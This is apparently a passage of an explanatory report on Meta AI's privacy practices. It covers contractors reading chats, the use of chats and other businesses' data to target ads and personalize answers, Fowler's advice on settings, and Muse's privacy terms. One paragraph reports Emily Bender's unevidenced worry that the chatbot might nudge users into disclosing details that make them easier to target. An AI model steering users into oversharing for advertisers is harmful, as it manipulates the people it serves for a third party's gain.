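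Companies also pay people to read conversations and judge how well the chatbot did. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, relayed a Business Insider report based on interviews with four of these workers. Meta had hired them through Alignerr and Outlier, which supply human reviewers for AI training. They described users who gave their real names, phone numbers and e-mail addresses, and talked to the chatbot as they would to a friend or romantic partner. Some users sent selfies or explicit photos. The workers also said unredacted personal data was more common in their Meta projects than in similar work for other Silicon Valley clients.

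A Meta spokesperson told Fortune that the company limits the personal information contractors see and instructs them how to handle any they come across. The spokesperson also said that contractors on personalization projects may see "certain personal information" as part of their work. Meta and the workers therefore agree that reviewers can sometimes tell who is talking, and differ mainly over how often. Accounts from four workers are not enough to establish the frequency, and their comparison of Meta with other clients is based on their impressions.

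Human review was common long before Meta AI. Smith recalls that in 2019 Apple contractors regularly heard sensitive Siri recordings, and that Amazon had thousands of people transcribing Alexa clips. Fowler had told readers to "just picture Zuckerberg watching" as they typed, but the report suggests that a contractor paid to grade the answer is much more likely to read a chat used for training. Meta tries to keep its finished models from repeating details such as a phone number, but a reviewer may already have read them.

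### From ads in the chat to ads because of the chat

Meta AI carried no advertising when Fowler tested it, but on an earnings call the week the app came out, Zuckerberg had said he saw "a large opportunity to show product recommendations or ads" in it. Fowler asked whether a chatbot that recommended a restaurant would be doing so because he might like the place or because someone had paid. Justin Brookman, director of technology policy at Consumer Reports, told him that personalized advertising powered by AI "is inherently adversarial", because an agent is supposed to work on the user's behalf.

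Meta (2025) announced in October that from 16 December it would use people's typed and spoken interactions with its AI features to personalize the posts, reels and ads on its platforms. In its example, a user who chats about hiking then starts to see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or ads for boots. The ads appear elsewhere on Meta's platforms, such as Instagram, rather than in the chatbot's answer.

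Meta began notifying users on 7 October. It said the change would apply in "most regions", and MacRumors (2025) reported that the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea were excluded for the time being. The change would not cover conversations from before 16 December. In November 2026, Meta still stated on its help pages that it could use chats to personalize content and ads "depending on your region".

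Meta argued that the change was small because liking a hiking Page had always affected what people saw, and chatting about hiking would now do the same. It said people would see more of what interested them and less of what did not. Christy Harris, who manages privacy and data policy at Meta, told reporters that people already assumed the company was doing this and that Meta wanted to be "super transparent" before it started. Roytburg (2025), in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*, contrasts this with the view of Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who said that chatbots create an "illusion of privacy" that leads people to confide things they would never post.

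Bender's point weakens the hiking comparison. Someone who likes a Page knows they are using a social network, whereas most of the users who asked Meta AI about their affairs and tax debts seem to have thought they were talking to a private assistant. Harris may be right that many people expected the change, but that doesn't justify denying a choice to those who object. Users can adjust their ads through the Ads Preferences tool, but they cannot exclude their chats as a source, as Fowler confirmed in December. Microsoft's Copilot also used the contents of chats to target ads, but its users could turn that off.

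Bender also feared that Meta's chatbot might start nudging people to disclose details that make them easier to target. She offered no evidence that this had happened, but the incentive she described is real, because longer and more personal conversations now give Meta more information to use in selling ads.

Meta says it does not show people ads based on conversations about their health, religious or philosophical beliefs, political views, sexual orientation, racial or ethnic origin, or trade union membership. Of the topics Fowler found in his Memory file, natural fertility techniques probably count as health. Divorce, child custody, a payday loan and tax evasion laws are not on Meta's list, although a person in financial trouble might well want to keep a question about a payday loan from advertisers. As Meta words it, the exclusion covers ads but not the posts and reels it recommends.

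Meta told Fortune in October 2025 that ads would not appear inside the chats. In June 2026, *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (Gangwar, 2026) still described such ads as a possible next step. Fowler's restaurant example had therefore not come true by then, although his broader prediction that Meta would use his chats to target him had come true in seven months.

### Information from other businesses

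Shops, game makers and other businesses have long told Meta what people do on their sites so that it can show more relevant ads. In June 2026, Meta's *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) announced that the company would also use this advertising data to personalize people's feeds and the chatbot's answers. In Meta's example, a person who buys a tent online then sees more reels about camping. If the same person asks Meta AI for weekend ideas, it might now suggest a campsite, even though they never mentioned camping on any Meta app.

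The change had begun to take effect by 30 July, starting with the United States and some other countries, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses* (2026). Meta stressed that it was not collecting new data.

Users can turn off the "Activity from other businesses" setting, and Meta will then stop using the information other businesses send it to personalize their ads, feeds and AI answers. Turning the setting off does not stop businesses from sending the information. Gangwar points out that Meta can still use it to improve its services, and concludes that Meta will use it to train Meta AI. That is a reasonable reading of a broad policy, but Meta did not mention training in its announcement.

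At the same time, Meta removed an older setting, "Your activity off Meta technologies", which let people disconnect this information from their accounts. Meta said it was "streamlining" two similar controls. They did overlap, but the remaining one governs only how Meta uses the data for personalization and doesn't let people disconnect it from their accounts.

### What Fowler tells users to do

Fowler's December guide opens by suggesting that readers log in to the chatbot and type, "roast me based on my chat history". If the insults are accurate, he says, it is time to change some settings. He also recommends deleting old chats, whatever Meta plans to do with them, because lawyers and governments can request them as evidence.

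The table combines his advice on Meta AI from both columns.

| Step | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a separate Meta AI account | Keeps Facebook and Instagram data out of the answers | Everything the user tells the chatbot, which Meta still stores and can use for training |
| Log out before asking | Keeps the question out of the user's account | The question itself, which still reaches Meta, and any name or address in it |
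| Delete all chats | Clears the chat history and generated images | Public posts, and any training Meta has already done |
| Delete individual memories | Removes chosen facts from the Memory file | The original chats, and whatever the chatbot remembers next |
| Remove public posts | Takes them off the user's profile and the public feed | Copies other people made, and their AI videos that include the user |
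| Tell the chatbot nothing you would not want to see on social media | Whatever the user holds back | What Meta knows from Facebook, Instagram and other businesses |

Fowler's menu paths have stayed fairly accurate. To delete chats, he sent readers to Settings, then "Data & privacy", "Manage your information" and "Delete all chats and media". Meta gave the same route in November 2026, and users reach Settings through the menu at the top left of the app. As the table indicates, deleting chats this way leaves public posts up, so people who want both gone have to delete the posts separately.

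To take down public posts, Fowler sends readers through the same menu to "Remove all public posts". The website still uses that label, but the app now calls the option "Remove all public vibes", after Meta's Vibes video service, so a reader following his instructions on a phone might not recognize it. Removing a video from public view does not delete it. It stays in the app's media section, and the user can post it again.

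To reach the app's memories, Fowler directed readers to Settings, then Memory. On Meta's help page in March 2026, the route went from the profile picture in the upper right corner straight to Memory. Meta had last updated that page about seven months earlier, before Fowler wrote his guide, so his directions may be more recent.

Fowler mentions the separate account only in the May column, but it may have become more useful since. Meta says it combines information from accounts a person has added to the same Accounts Center, and that chats on a WhatsApp account left outside it do not affect what the person sees on their other accounts. If Meta treats a standalone Meta AI account the same way, keeping it out of the Accounts Center should prevent a question about a payday loan from affecting the user's Instagram ads. Adding it later would undo the separation. A separate account does not help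 people who use the chatbot inside Facebook or Instagram, because they are already signed in to the account they want to keep apart.

Fowler advised logging out because Meta AI had no temporary chat. People who now have Incognito Chat can use that instead, and everyone else can still log out. TechRepublic notes that Meta's launch announcement did not state a separate training policy for Incognito Chat, but if Meta cannot read the messages, as it says, it cannot train on them either.

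The deletions come too late to stop Meta from receiving the information. Meta does not say in its October 2025 announcement whether deleting a chat about hiking also removes hiking from the interests it uses to choose ads. Fowler's rule about social media avoids this problem and does not depend on where Meta puts its buttons, but it is the hardest advice to follow because it rules out many of the questions for which people find a chatbot most useful. Anyone who wants to ask about a debt or a divorce is better off asking while logged out, without including names.

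Fowler acknowledged that people who protect their privacy may get less useful answers, because the chatbot has less information about them. A user who logs out also cannot return to the conversation later. He thought privacy was worth these drawbacks because "bots are not friends". For ChatGPT and Gemini, he suggested replacing memory with short written instructions on how the chatbot should answer, but he offered no equivalent for Meta AI. Meta AI users may lose less anyway, if Bloomberg was right that the app made poor use of the information it had about them.

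Since July 2026, readers in the United States have also had a reason to turn off "Activity from other businesses", a step neither column includes. It is one of the few Meta settings that limit what shapes the chatbot's answers before the user asks anything.

### Muse's privacy terms

Meta has made stronger promises for Muse, the separate AI agent whose shared links exposed some users' documents in October 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse does not share people's conversations with its ad systems and that they can opt out of having their interactions used to train its models. Training is on unless the user turns it off, as Fried reports, and Meta expects to earn money from Muse by taking a small fee on transactions. Neither promise appears to extend to the Meta AI app. Meta's November 2026 help page for the app still lists improving its AI and, in some regions, personalizing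 ads among its uses of chats. Critics doubt the promises even for Muse. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* calls the advertising promise "a policy rather than a property of the system", at least until Meta releases a version that encrypts the user's data with a key only the user holds, which it planned to do later in 2026. Until then, Meta could change the policy without rebuilding anything. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, reports in EPIC's *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that many people suspect Muse is another way for Meta to gather as much personal data as possible. An agent that handles e-mail and payments will see far more of that data than a chatbot does.
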